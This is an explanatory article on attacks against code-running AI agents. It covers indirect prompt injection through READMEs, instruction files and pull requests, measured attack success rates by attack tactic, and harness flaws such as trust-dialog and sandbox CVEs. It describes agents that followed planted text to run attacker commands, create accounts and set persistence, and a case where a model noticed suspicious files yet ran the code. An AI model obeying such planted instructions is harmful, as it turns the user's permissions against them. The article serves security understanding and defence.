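# How attackers use AI agents that run code to install malware and disrupt operations

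## How AI agents run code, and what arbitrary code execution means

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act on a computer as well as write text. For programmers, the most useful tool is the shell, a program that runs typed commands. An agent with a shell can install software, edit files, start and stop programs, and send data across a network. Many companies now use such agents for routine programming, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Cursor. Anyone who directs an agent can do the same things on the same computer, and attackers have found several ways to direct one without owning the machine or knowing its passwords.

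### The agent loop

Suppose a programmer downloads a small web application that a colleague wrote and asks an agent to set it up and check that it works. Roughly the following happens.

1. A program on the programmer's computer, which engineers call the harness, sends the request to the model together with a list of the tools on offer.
2. The model has no information about the project yet, so its first reply is a request to open the README, the text file in which programmers explain what a project needs. The harness opens the file and adds its contents to the conversation.
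3. The model's next reply is a shell command that would install the libraries the README lists.
4. The harness checks whether its rules let that command run without a person's approval. If they do, or if the programmer approves, the harness hands the command to the shell and the shell runs it.
5. The command prints an error, because one library needs a newer version of Python. The harness adds the error to the conversation and sends the whole thing back to the model.
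6. The model proposes a different command, which works, and then another that runs the project's tests. The tests pass. The model writes a message to the programmer and requests no further tool, and the loop ends.

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the same cycle in general terms. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool. If it requests a tool, the agent runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, though these phases blend together. A person may type one sentence at the start and see nothing more until the end. In the example in Anthropic's *Getting started with loops*, someone asks for a "like" button, and the agent reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and returns a result for the person to check.

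"On its own, a model can only propose shell commands," OpenAI writes. The model produces text, and the harness acts on some of it. This division matters for security because a check can stop a proposed command before the harness runs it.

Everything a tool returns also joins the same stream of text as the programmer's request. In the example, the colleague wrote the README and strangers wrote the library that printed the error. After a few turns, most of the text the model is working from may come from people the programmer has never met.

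How much an agent can do depends on its tools, and a shell is an unusually broad tool. OpenAI contrasts it with an older tool that ran only Python, whereas an agent with a shell can also run programs in Go or Java, or start a server. In practice, the agent is limited only by what the computer can do. *Preventing Unexpected Code Execution in AI Agents* describes a much narrower agent, which the developer Velida built to answer questions about his own health data. Its twelve tools are all read-only, and each runs code that he wrote and compiled in advance. If a tool expects a date, it rejects anything else. An attacker who gained complete control of the model's output could request the step count for the wrong week, but could not run a command, because none of the tools does that.

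### Whose permissions the command carries

A program normally gets the permissions of the operating system account that started it, so a command that the harness runs usually has the permissions of the person who launched the agent. The operating system does not distinguish commands that the person typed from commands that a model proposed. The install command in the example can therefore read any private documents and saved passwords for other services that the programmer's account can read, even though the web application needs none of them.

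Coding agents commonly inherit permissive user credentials, according to *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, a July 2026 paper on securing these agents. When an agent acts with a human's credentials, it becomes harder to tell afterwards who did what, a problem that TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* calls an attribution gap.

Products differ in when they require the user's approval. According to Daniel Vaughan's *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained* (2026), the default setting in OpenAI's Codex let the agent read and edit files and run commands freely inside the project folder, but required approval for access beyond it. Under that rule, the agent in the example could open the README and run the tests without approval, but would probably need it to download libraries from the internet. The programmer would then be approving a command that brings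 in code they have not read. Approval prompts and sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a process can reach, reduce the harm from a bad command but do not remove its cause.

### Arbitrary code execution before agents

The worst outcome of an attack on an AI agent that runs code is arbitrary code execution, which means the attacker can run code of their choice on someone else's machine. When the attacker can do this over a network, security engineers call it remote code execution (RCE). They were using the term "arbitrary code execution" long before language models could use tools.

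Arbitrary code execution traditionally results from a flaw in software. The textbook example is a buffer overflow, in which a program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for input but doesn't check the input's length. An attacker sends more than fits, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory, including the value that determines which instruction the processor runs next. The attacker sets that value to point to their own code, which arrived as part of the input, and the processor runs it. This works because most computers keep code and data in the same memory, without a general distinction between them.

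Other flaws also let attackers run arbitrary code. In December 2021, engineers learned that attackers could make Log4j, a widely used logging library, fetch and run outside code by getting a certain kind of text into a log message. The flaw, called Log4Shell, affected many services, including Apple's iCloud, Minecraft and the game store Steam.

The attacker's code starts with the permissions of the program that contained the flaw. Someone who exploits a flaw in a web browser can act as the browser's user, but needs another flaw to act as the computer's administrator. Once the software's maker fixes a flaw and customers install the fix, the attacker has to find a new one.

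### What changes when running code is the product's purpose

AI agents that run code can already turn text into running code, because customers want them to. This spares an attacker the hard part, which is finding a way to do this, and the attacker needs only some influence over which code the agent runs. OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, counts generating and running code among the built-in tools of agents, along with browsing the web and doing mathematics.

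Patching is a weaker remedy for coding agents than for ordinary software. A developer can fix a program that fails to check the length of its input, but cannot remove a coding agent's ability to run commands without removing the reason to use it. The attacker's commands also look ordinary, because they come from a program the user installed and run under the user's account. This is one reason endpoint detection, the security software that watches a computer for signs of attack, can miss them.

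NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, studied a data-analysis system that turned users' requests into code and ran it. The team found a way to achieve remote code execution. It traced the error to the way systems of this design trust the generated code, even though the model that wrote it was following instructions from an untrusted source. NVIDIA concludes that systems should treat anything a model generates as untrusted input.

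The attacker doesn't have to be the person using the agent. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as a file, a web page or a bug report, and the agent follows them. Kai Greshake and colleagues described the technique in 2023 and used it successfully against GPT-4 and other models. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a system for testing agents against attack, includes a case in which an attacker puts malicious instructions in a project's README to make a coding agent run unsafe code.

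Suppose that the README in the setup example also contains, below the genuine installation steps, an instruction to run one more command. The model receives the programmer's request and the README as a single body of text. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, and a model may well do so, but nothing in the design guarantees it. If the model runs the command, the result closely resembles a buffer overflow, because material that should have been only data has worked as instructions. Processor makers eventually added a hardware feature that marks regions of memory as data and refuses to run them, but language models have no equally reliable marker. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, because the models do not distinguish between data and instructions.

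Whoever wrote the README has no account on the programmer's computer, but the agent in effect does, and the planted line gives the writer a way to use that access. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate authority tricks it into using that authority on their behalf. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with two agents. One manages settings on GitHub, the site where many programmers store their code, and holds a powerful access token. During a handover, the token leaks to a second agent that was supposed to have few permissions. An attacker doesn't need to see the token to exploit this. They send the second agent a request, and it uses the token to make a private project public or to delete it.

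A confused deputy can do damage without running any code. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A crafted email could make the assistant send out confidential data using the victim's permissions. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and knew of no affected customers. If a confused deputy can also run shell commands, the same kind of trick can lead to arbitrary code execution.

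Besides READMEs, outside text or code can reach an agent through instruction files, skills, plug-ins and build pipelines. An instruction file is a text file in a project folder that an agent automatically reads as guidance. Programmers often share these files in online communities and project templates, SC Media reports. A skill or plug-in is an add-on that gives an agent new instructions, tools or code. For example, Anthropic suggests that users write down their manual checks as a skill so that the agent can perform them. A build pipeline is the automated system that tests, packages and publishes software, so an agent working inside one can affect everyone who later installs that software.

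OWASP rates the threat from malicious skills as critical, according to *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026), a study carried out with the company Transurban.

### OWASP's category: "Unexpected Code Execution"

The Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, 2025), released in December 2025, gives this danger its own entry. More than 100 researchers and practitioners contributed to it, and its review board included people from the US standards institute NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. Many contributors work for companies that sell security products, so the list is better evidence of what the profession worries about than of how often each danger occurs.

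The fifth entry, ASI05, is "Unexpected Code Execution". Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the project, summarises it as unsafe code generation, unsafe deserialization or shell execution, triggered by crafted prompts or poisoned inputs. Deserialization rebuilds a program's stored objects from data, and it can run code if the data is malicious. Velida distinguishes the entry by its outcome, in which the attacker takes over the computer or container where the agent runs, breaks out of a sandbox, or gains persistence, meaning access that survives a restart. Controls on an agent's tools are not enough to protect against these outcomes, and the machine itself needs protection.

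In the launch announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) give a demonstration against Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent, as the example for this category. Sotiropoulos's slides describe the steps and credit the security firm Positive Security. Auto-GPT received a routine task that led it to a web page under the attacker's control. The page contained instructions to download and run a script, and the agent followed them. This ran the attacker's commands inside a container, a form of sandbox. The commands then exploited mistakes in the container's configuration to get out and run on the computer underneath. The demonstration combined the new route, using planted text to get an agent to run code, with the old one of exploiting ordinary software weaknesses.

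The word "unexpected" makes the category ambiguous for coding agents, which are expected to run code, but not an attacker's code. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures with 451 records within the scope of OWASP's list, assigns the category when code or a command "reaches a path that should not have been executable". A strict reading excludes the poisoned README, because the agent's shell is supposed to be executable. Such a case might be recorded as a hijacked goal or a misused tool instead, although Sotiropoulos's summary would plainly include it. The registry allows several codes for one record, which reduces this problem. Still, a count of "unexpected code execution" does not measure how many agents ran an attacker's commands, and the registry warns against using the codes to estimate real-world risk.

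The evidence behind the list has grown since December 2025. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* compares two editions of OWASP's broader report on agent security. The 2025 edition catalogued plausible threats, while the 2026 edition cites published software vulnerabilities, makers' advisories and breach reports for nearly every category. Most of the new attack data concerned coding agents, which also made up 28 of the 53 agent projects OWASP was tracking.

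### Microsoft's warning about agents on Windows

The danger extends beyond programmers' tools. In late 2025 Microsoft was testing a feature that lets agents work on an ordinary Windows computer, where they click, type and scroll through applications as a person would. *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), Microsoft's support page for the feature, warns of indirect prompt injection, which the company calls cross-prompt injection. Malicious content in a document or an application's interface can override the agent's instructions and cause "unintended actions like data exfiltration or malware installation."

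Microsoft reported no such incident, so the warning is about a possibility. It still has some credibility because Microsoft makes both Windows and the agent, and has little to gain from alarming its customers. Microsoft also states in its design principles that agents are open to attack "in the same ways any other user or software components are".

Microsoft's design gives each agent its own account, instead of the usual practice of letting it use the user's, so that its actions can be distinguished from the user's. Under Microsoft's principles, an agent may not have more permissions than its user. The feature is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on, which enables it for everyone who uses the computer. As of December 2025, an agent could request access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. By default, Windows would ask the user for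 consent, and the user could always allow access, decide each time or refuse. These limits do narrow an agent's access, but many people keep nearly everything they care about in those six folders, and an agent with permission to use them can change the files as well as read them.

### Two neighbouring problems

When attackers hijack an agent, the victim supplies the AI, the computer and the permissions. News about AI and malware often concerns a different case, in which criminals use their own AI system, under their own account, to write malicious programs. They still have to get the finished program onto the victim's computer, and the victim may not use AI at all. In a case between these two, an intruder who already has a foothold on a computer gives orders to the agent installed there. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform* would class this as a direct attack, not an indirect one, because the intruder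 types the instructions. It still belongs with hijacked agents because the intruder is abusing the victim's authority.

A separate problem is that models can write insecure code with no attacker involved. Kaspersky's *The hidden dangers of AI coding* cites a study by Veracode, which tested more than a hundred models on tasks in Java, Python, C# and JavaScript. The leading models' code compiled 90% of the time, up from less than 20% under two years earlier, but 45% of the code contained a classic vulnerability, a share that had hardly changed. Both companies sell security products, but if the figures are even roughly right, a good deal of new software contains flaws that someone could later exploit, perhaps to achieve arbitrary code execution in the traditional sense. That attack would come after the software was in use, and it would work equally well if a human had written the same code.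 An attacker who steers an agent can have it run a command while it is doing its job, without waiting for anyone to release flawed software.

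## Hidden instructions in text that an agent reads

An attacker can use indirect prompt injection without contacting the agent. They leave text where the agent is likely to read it, then wait for someone to give the agent a task that leads it there.

*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual course of an attack on a coding agent. A programmer asks for something routine, such as reorganising a project's code. The agent reads the project's files to learn its conventions, and one of those files contains a sentence from the attacker that presents an extra task as a normal part of the work. The model mistakes the sentence for a project requirement and proposes a command to satisfy it. The command runs with the programmer's permissions unless the harness stops it.

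A plain description of the goal, without any code, can be enough for the planted text to work, because the model works out the commands. In one test by Liu and colleagues, the text instructed an agent to look for saved passwords to cloud services. The agent first searched the whole disk, found that this was slow, and narrowed the search to the user's own folders. An agent that meets an error tries something else, unlike ordinary malware, which follows a fixed script and may fail on a computer that its author did not expect.

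Almost anything an agent reads can carry hidden instructions. In the coding tool Windsurf, a file name was enough, because the program added file names to the model's prompt. An agent that summarises an inbox or a Slack channel reads whatever strangers have sent there. A chatbot that follows hidden instructions produces bad text, which its user can ignore, but an agent may have run a command before its user reads anything. All these attacks work only if the model follows the instructions, unlike flaws that let a project's settings run code regardless of what the model does.

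### How often it worked in 2025

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how often planted text led two popular coding tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, to run a malicious command. Their testing system, AIShellJack, paired each of five instruction files that programmers share online with a real open-source project of 1,400 to 10,000 lines. For each test, the system added one malicious request to the instruction file, opened the project, asked the agent to reorganise the code according to the file, and recorded every command the agent ran over the next three minutes.

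The researchers based 314 malicious requests on a library of commands that security teams run to test their own defences. The requests covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods that real attackers use. The researchers tried each request on all five projects with Cursor in its automatic mode, in which Cursor chooses the model. On one project, they also tried each request in both tools with each of two models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all five projects, they ran 2,826 tests.

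In Cursor's automatic mode, between 67% and 84% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. With Claude Sonnet 4, 69% succeeded in Cursor and 52% in Copilot. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, 77% succeeded in Cursor and 41% in Copilot. Since the rates for the same model differed so much between the two tools, the software around a model evidently matters as well as the model's training.

The rates by category are for Cursor's automatic mode, averaged over the five projects. Some requests belong to more than one category.

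| What the attacker is trying to do | Number of requests | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gain a first foothold (initial access) | 3 | 93.3% |
| Learn about the computer and its files (discovery) | 56 | 91.1% |
| Damage or disrupt (impact) | 20 | 83.0% |
| Communicate with the compromised computer (command and control) | 17 | 80.0% |
| Gather data (collection) | 20 | 77.0% |
| Run malicious code (execution) | 30 | 75.3% |
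| Gain higher permissions (privilege escalation) | 38 | 71.5% |
| Steal passwords and keys (credential access) | 39 | 68.2% |
| Avoid security tools (defense evasion) | 113 | 67.6% |
| Keep access after a restart (persistence) | 37 | 62.7% |
| Send data out (exfiltration) | 9 | 55.6% |

The top figure means little because it is based on only three requests. The high rate for discovery has a fairly innocent explanation, since a coding agent might list files or settings anyway. The rates further down the table are more worrying because they are for actions that have little to do with reorganising code. Agents created new user accounts, changed how the computer checks logins, and set up tasks that would restore an attacker's access later.

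Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent ran the malicious command or a recognisable part of it, even if the command achieved nothing. This broad definition doesn't seem to have inflated the results much. Two of the researchers checked 339 tests by hand and found that the agent had completed the intended action in about 90% of the attacks counted as successful.

Other choices in the design did favour the attacker. The researchers let both tools run every command without asking, which they say many programmers do for convenience, and removed openly hostile words from the requests. In a smaller experiment with 20 requests, between 15 and 19 of the attacks worked whatever the user asked the agent to do. The wording of the planted text mattered much more, as one alternative wording worked once and another never worked. The headline rates therefore apply to an attacker who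 has found a good wording, and a carelessly written line in a README would do much worse. The researchers also ran each test only once, so the figures for the smaller categories could easily change if the tests were repeated.

The bigger problem is that the models date from the first half of 2025, and their developers have replaced them several times since. The 2026 article by the same researchers repeats these measurements and adds none for newer models. The measurements are good evidence that the attack worked, across many kinds of harm, on products then in wide use, but they don't show how often it works now.

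### Commands that look like part of the job

Openly hostile text has become less reliable as a way to attack agents. In 2026 the maintainer of jqwik, a tool for testing Java programs, grew tired of programmers who rely on AI and planted an instruction for agents to delete their users' tests and code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but some other agents did not. Researchers trying to get past such detection have mostly stopped using suspicious instructions and instead arrange for the harm to result from a step the agent would take anyway.

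NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* shows the two approaches side by side. For a talk in August 2025, the company's researchers invented a small data-analysis library and published it on GitHub. Posing as an outsider, they filed an issue (a public bug report) claiming that a feature was broken and that a certain command would reproduce the error. The command would download and run the researchers' code. An early demonstration agent from Anthropic that worked by looking at the screen ran the command. Anthropic had released that agent with a warning about this danger. Cursor refused to run the command and told the user why.

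The researchers then moved the download into a software package and submitted a pull request (a proposed change to a project) that added the package to the library's list of required software. When a user asked Cursor to review open pull requests, it installed everything on the list to test the change. Installing the package ran the researchers' code and gave them control of the computer. Cursor had recognised a dangerous command when it could read one, but a careful reviewer would normally install a package to test a change. NVIDIA assumed that the user had allowed Cursor to run commands automatically, and it does not report how many times the researchers tried the attack. NVIDIA also recommends its own security tools.

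In June 2026, Mozilla's 0DIN, which pays researchers for finding flaws in AI systems and sells security services, took the idea further. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) prepared a project whose files looked ordinary and asked Claude Code to get it running. The agent installed the required libraries and tried to start the program, which stopped with an error message that named the command to fix it. The agent ran that command, which started a setup script. The script then fetched another command from a source the attackers controlled and ran it. This gave the attackers a connection through which they could type commands as the programmer, while the programmer saw two lines of routine setup messages.

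Hall and Engelbrecht stress that the final command was never in the project, so nobody could have found it by reviewing the files. But anyone could read the script that fetched and ran this unknown command, and a careful reviewer would have objected to it. A programmer who followed the same instructions by hand would also have lost control of their computer, but the agent went through the steps quickly, without the pause in which a person might have opened the script. The report describes a single successful run and doesn't give the model's version or the number of attempts, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is.

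"Friendly Fire", a 2026 demonstration by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, targeted agents doing a security review. Companies that make coding agents encourage customers to use them to check other people's code for weaknesses, so the agents read files that nobody trusts yet. The institute's researchers copied geopy, a real library for looking up addresses and coordinates, and added a malicious program, some supporting files and a few lines of documentation recommending a security check that started the malicious program. They then asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to test the library's security.

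Both agents ran the program. The institute developed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it worked without changes on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The researchers had chosen modes in which a second AI system judges each command and consults the user only about those that seem risky. That system did not consult the user about the command to run this program. In some runs Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files were not part of the real library, and in others Opus 4.8 noticed that the program did not match its supplied source code, but both models misjudged these signs and ran the program anyway.

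The AI Now Institute reports that it repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but gives no success rate. Its researchers stopped once their code was running and did not try to break out of a sandbox. They informed both companies, whose disclosure policies do not cover this kind of attack. In the same document, the institute argues against rapidly adopting AI to defend critical infrastructure, so it had a reason to want the demonstration to succeed. However, it also published a harmless version of the attack, which makes this the easiest of the demonstrations for other researchers to test independently.

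### An instruction file in a Downloads folder

In all of these cases, researchers attacked their own computers, but the start-up Forever Security, which sells software that monitors agents, reports an attempt on a customer's. In *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on October 22, 2026, the company says its product stopped the customer's coding agent from installing a package already known to be malicious, and that no malicious code ran. The company traced the instruction to install the package to an instruction file in the customer's Downloads folder, written to look like engineering notes. Codex reads such a file automatically when it starts in the same folder. Forever Security says the file would have made the agent change its own settings, after which the attacker could have installed malware or taken over the customer's account with the agent's maker.

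Nobody knew how the file had got there. The company attributes it to a website, since a web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click. An operating system warns users before running a downloaded program, but a text file triggers no such warning. The researchers built a web page that saved a file this way and got the whole sequence to work with both Codex and Claude Code. For the Codex test, they used the attacker's file and the real package on an isolated virtual machine.

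This shows that the route is possible, but not that the attacker took it. Other routes, such as an archive that the customer unpacked, would have left the same file in the same folder. The customer is anonymous and has not given its own account. Forever Security says that about half its customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder, but it sells monitoring for agents, so it presumably attracts customers who use agents heavily. Even so, if the report is accurate, someone outside a laboratory wrote a malicious instruction file for coding agents, and an agent had begun to follow it. The attack on the coding tool Cline earlier in 2026 got further and put unwanted software on users' computers.

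### Can anyone remove the weakness?

Many security specialists doubt that the problem of hidden instructions can be solved, and their argument starts from SQL injection, an older problem that programmers did solve. In an SQL injection attack, someone types database code into a form on a website. A badly written website pastes that code into a command for its database, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that the database cannot treat the input as a command.

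In December 2025, David C, the National Cyber Security Centre's technical director for platforms research, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why language models lack a similar remedy. A database handles commands and data differently, so engineers can keep the two apart. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. He gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score a job application. If the applicant hides a sentence in the application telling the model to approve the candidate, that sentence influences the prediction in the same way as the recruiter's request.

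Developers can train a model to give more weight to its user's instructions, label outside material as data, or scan that material for signs of an attack. David C thinks each of these defences tries to impose a boundary between instructions and data on a technology that has none. He therefore prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". An ordinary confused deputy is a program with a mistake that someone can fix, but a language model is confusable because of how it works. He concludes that designers should ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, and should not use a language model if the answer is intolerable.

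Liu and colleagues likewise call the root cause architectural, and the AI Now Institute believes that developers cannot fix it in the model. Some of the companies with the most to gain from a solution have said much the same. In *New prompt injection papers*, the software developer Simon Willison welcomed another large AI laboratory's conclusion that the problem remains unsolved and that filters are too unreliable to depend on. He also discussed *The Attacker Moves Second*, which found that attackers who adapt to a defence can get past it.

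The argument establishes that nobody can currently guarantee a model will ignore planted instructions, but not how often a model will follow them. Email filters also lack a firm boundary between spam and ordinary mail, yet they have made spam a minor nuisance. If developers could make these attacks succeed rarely enough, the lack of a guarantee might matter little in practice.

The 0DIN attack would probably still work even if a model could tell with certainty which words came from its user and which came from a file, because the programmer wanted the agent to follow the project's setup instructions. An agent that ignored every instruction in a file could not install most software. It has to decide which of a stranger's instructions are reasonable for the task, and a label identifying the source would help only by making the agent more cautious.

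### The success rates that developers report

Developers cite test results in response to the sceptics. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, called it "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Attacks succeeded in none of the 129 scenarios in the company's tests of agents that use a web browser, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

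For coding, Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm that read Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5, gives a rate of 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8. In June, Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5, released alongside Fable 5, had the best result yet on an external prompt-injection test by Gray Swan.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's August 2026 figures for two kinds of attack. When the attacker typed instructions to the model directly, GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 0.05% of the time. These direct attacks came from another AI system that OpenAI had trained to find them. When the instructions were in material that an agent read, such as a web page or a code repository, the average success rates were 3.77% for Sol and 3.32% and 2.94% for two related models, Terra and Luna. Indirect injection, the kind that matters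 for hijacked agents, was about 75 times as likely as direct injection to work on Sol.

These rates are far below the 41% to 84% that AIShellJack recorded, but the tests are too different to compare the rates directly. Even for the same model, results can vary widely with the setting. VentureBeat reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, all 200 attempts against it in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with no additional safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded.

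Developers also choose which tests to publish, and both companies sell the products they are grading. I would not put much weight on the difference between one company's 2% and another's 3%. The fall from one generation to the next on the same test is better evidence, and that improvement looks real. Both companies have since released newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

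### Why a low rate can still matter

An attacker whose text fails can usually try again. If attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 3% per attempt, that is 26% after ten attempts and 95% after a hundred.

Real attempts are not independent, so repetition helps an attacker less than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for a model from late 2025. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time and a hundred succeeded 63% of the time. The formula would predict 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The gap is probably because some situations resist nearly every attack while others give way quickly, so additional attempts are often wasted. Repetition still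 turned a rate that sounds tolerable into one that does not, so a published rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts behind it. The 2.0% for Opus 5 allows for 15 attempts, which makes it a stronger result than 2.0% at the first try.

An attacker can make repeated attempts without returning to the same victim. An instruction planted in a popular project stays there until someone removes it, and each agent that reads it gives the attacker another chance without further work. If 10,000 agents read it and one in a thousand obeys, the attacker compromises ten computers. One of them may belong to a programmer who can publish software that many other people install.

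Attackers can also repeat their attempts in private, because anyone can subscribe to a coding agent. They can test versions of an attack on their own computers and plant only the one that works. The average success rate over thousands of test attacks is therefore a poor guide to the success rate of the best attack a patient person could find. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Code running Opus 5, the model with the 0% and 2.0% results. The attack hid the harmful step inside ordinary handling of downloaded files, and he put its success rate at 80%, as Willison reported. Claude Code was in auto mode, where a second AI system vets commands. Anthropic had recently made this mode the default. In a few cases, auto mode blocked the agent's attempts to stop the harmful code.

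Rehberger's figure and Anthropic's can both be right, because he measured one attack that he already knew worked. David C advises companies to log failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need to refine an attack and the early failures may expose them. But an attacker who practises on their own subscription leaves those failures on their own computer, so the victim's logs begin with the version that works.

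## Settings files, plug-ins and extensions that run code without persuading the model

Planted text works only if it misleads the model. Other attacks bypass the model by exploiting the harness, which performs many actions without the model's input.

When a programmer starts a coding agent in a project folder, the harness typically reads the project's settings, loads plug-ins, starts any helper programs the settings call for and, if the user wants one, sets up a sandbox. The model receives its first request only after these steps. Some settings name a command for the harness to run. A shared settings file is the easiest way for a team to have the same program tidy the code after every edit, for example. But a stranger who writes the settings file also chooses the command that the harness runs.

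The model may refuse to act on a line planted in the README of the colleague's web application. But if an attacker puts a command in a settings file, the harness may run it while starting up, before the model has read anything. The success rates that Anthropic and OpenAI publish therefore don't cover this kind of attack. Training the model better cannot prevent it, so the developer has to fix the harness.

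Such a repair is at least more dependable than training, because a harness follows fixed rules. The developer can find the faulty step, correct it and test the correction. Engineers track these repairs by CVE number, each of which identifies one flaw in a public catalogue run by the US non-profit MITRE. An entry normally gives the version that fixes the flaw. Most flaws also receive a CVSS severity score from 0 to 10, where 9 and above is critical.

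### Claude Code and the trust dialog

When a user starts Claude Code in a new folder, it asks whether they trust the folder, and nothing in the project should run until they agree. In versions before 1.0.111, a project's code could run before they agreed, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025).

The question therefore did not protect cautious users. By the time they decided that the folder looked suspicious and refused, the attacker's code might already have run with their permissions. The attacker still needed them to start Claude Code inside the hostile folder. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a severity of 8.7 under the current version of CVSS and 8.8 under the older one.

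In its advisory, which GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) reproduces, Anthropic attributes the flaw to a bug in how it built the dialog and thanks an outside researcher for reporting it. Claude Code normally updates itself, so most users received the fix without doing anything.

The same dialog had also failed in another way. MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes a flaw that affected computers with a recent version of Yarn, a program that installs JavaScript libraries. A project could use a Yarn plug-in to run code before the user had answered the dialog's question. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.39. The Yarn case suggests that the dialog's guarantee is hard to keep because a harness starts other programs that also read the project's files, and the developer has to make sure that none of them runs code from the project before the user answers.

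### Gemini CLI and the sandbox

Programmers can also run an agent in a build pipeline, for example to review each pull request. Nobody is there to say whether a folder should be trusted, so Google's Gemini CLI used to trust whatever folder it was working in. If a stranger's pull request included a settings file, Gemini CLI would load it.

A flaw in Gemini CLI let an attacker's commands run before the sandbox that should have contained them had started. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), the entry for CVE-2026-12537, traces the flaw to the code that launches the sandbox. That code used values from the project's settings without making them safe, which let an attacker run commands on the underlying computer. The security firm Novee, whose researcher Elad Meged reported the flaw, stressed that the attacker could be an outsider with no privileges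 (The Hacker News, 2026). Build pipelines often hold the passwords for publishing software, so an attacker might have been able to reach the project's users.

OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), an entry in an open database of software flaws, carries Google's advisory of April 24, 2026, with a severity of 10.0, the maximum. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) also lists 10.0 under the current version of CVSS, but only 7.8 under the older one. The 10.0 in the April advisory was also calculated with the older version, so the change of formula does not explain the gap. Scorers can evidently reach quite different numbers for the same flaw, because they have to judge such things as whether the attack counts as coming over a network and whether a victim has to do anything. The April score reflects the most severe answer to both questions.

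Google said the problem affected only "headless" use, in which no person is at the keyboard. It fixed Gemini CLI in version 0.39.1 and the companion tool for GitHub's build pipelines in version 0.1.22. Gemini CLI now loads a project's settings in a pipeline only if someone has explicitly marked the folder as trusted. Google advises maintainers to mark it as trusted if the material comes from trusted collaborators, and otherwise to read its guidance and harden the pipeline first. The fix leaves that decision to maintainers, and one who marks everything as trusted to get a broken pipeline working again could bring back much of the danger.

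OSV also includes a flaw that an attacker could exploit only by misleading the model. Gemini CLI's "yolo" mode runs tools without asking for approval. It ignored the details of the user's list of permitted commands, so allowing one harmless command in effect allowed them all. An attacker could have put instructions in a bug report that Gemini CLI was sorting, and if the model had followed them, the harness would have run any command the model proposed. Google's fix makes the harness enforce the list.

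Better model training would have made the attack through the bug report less likely to work, but would not have affected the attack through the settings file. Improvements to the harness helped against both. Once the harness enforces the list, it blocks forbidden commands no matter how often a misled model proposes them.

### Plugin4Shell and the reviewed version

Plug-ins are also risky because their authors can change them after people have installed them. Authors usually keep a plug-in's code and its history in their own online repository, and a marketplace tells agents where to find it. The marketplace can guard against later changes by pinning the plug-in to a version that a reviewer has approved. It records that version's 40-character identifier, so every agent that installs the plug-in should get the code the reviewer saw.

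In September 2026, three researchers at the security company AIR disclosed that this protection had failed in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains that the agents requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plug-in's repository could make an agent install different code while the agent still appeared to use the pinned version.

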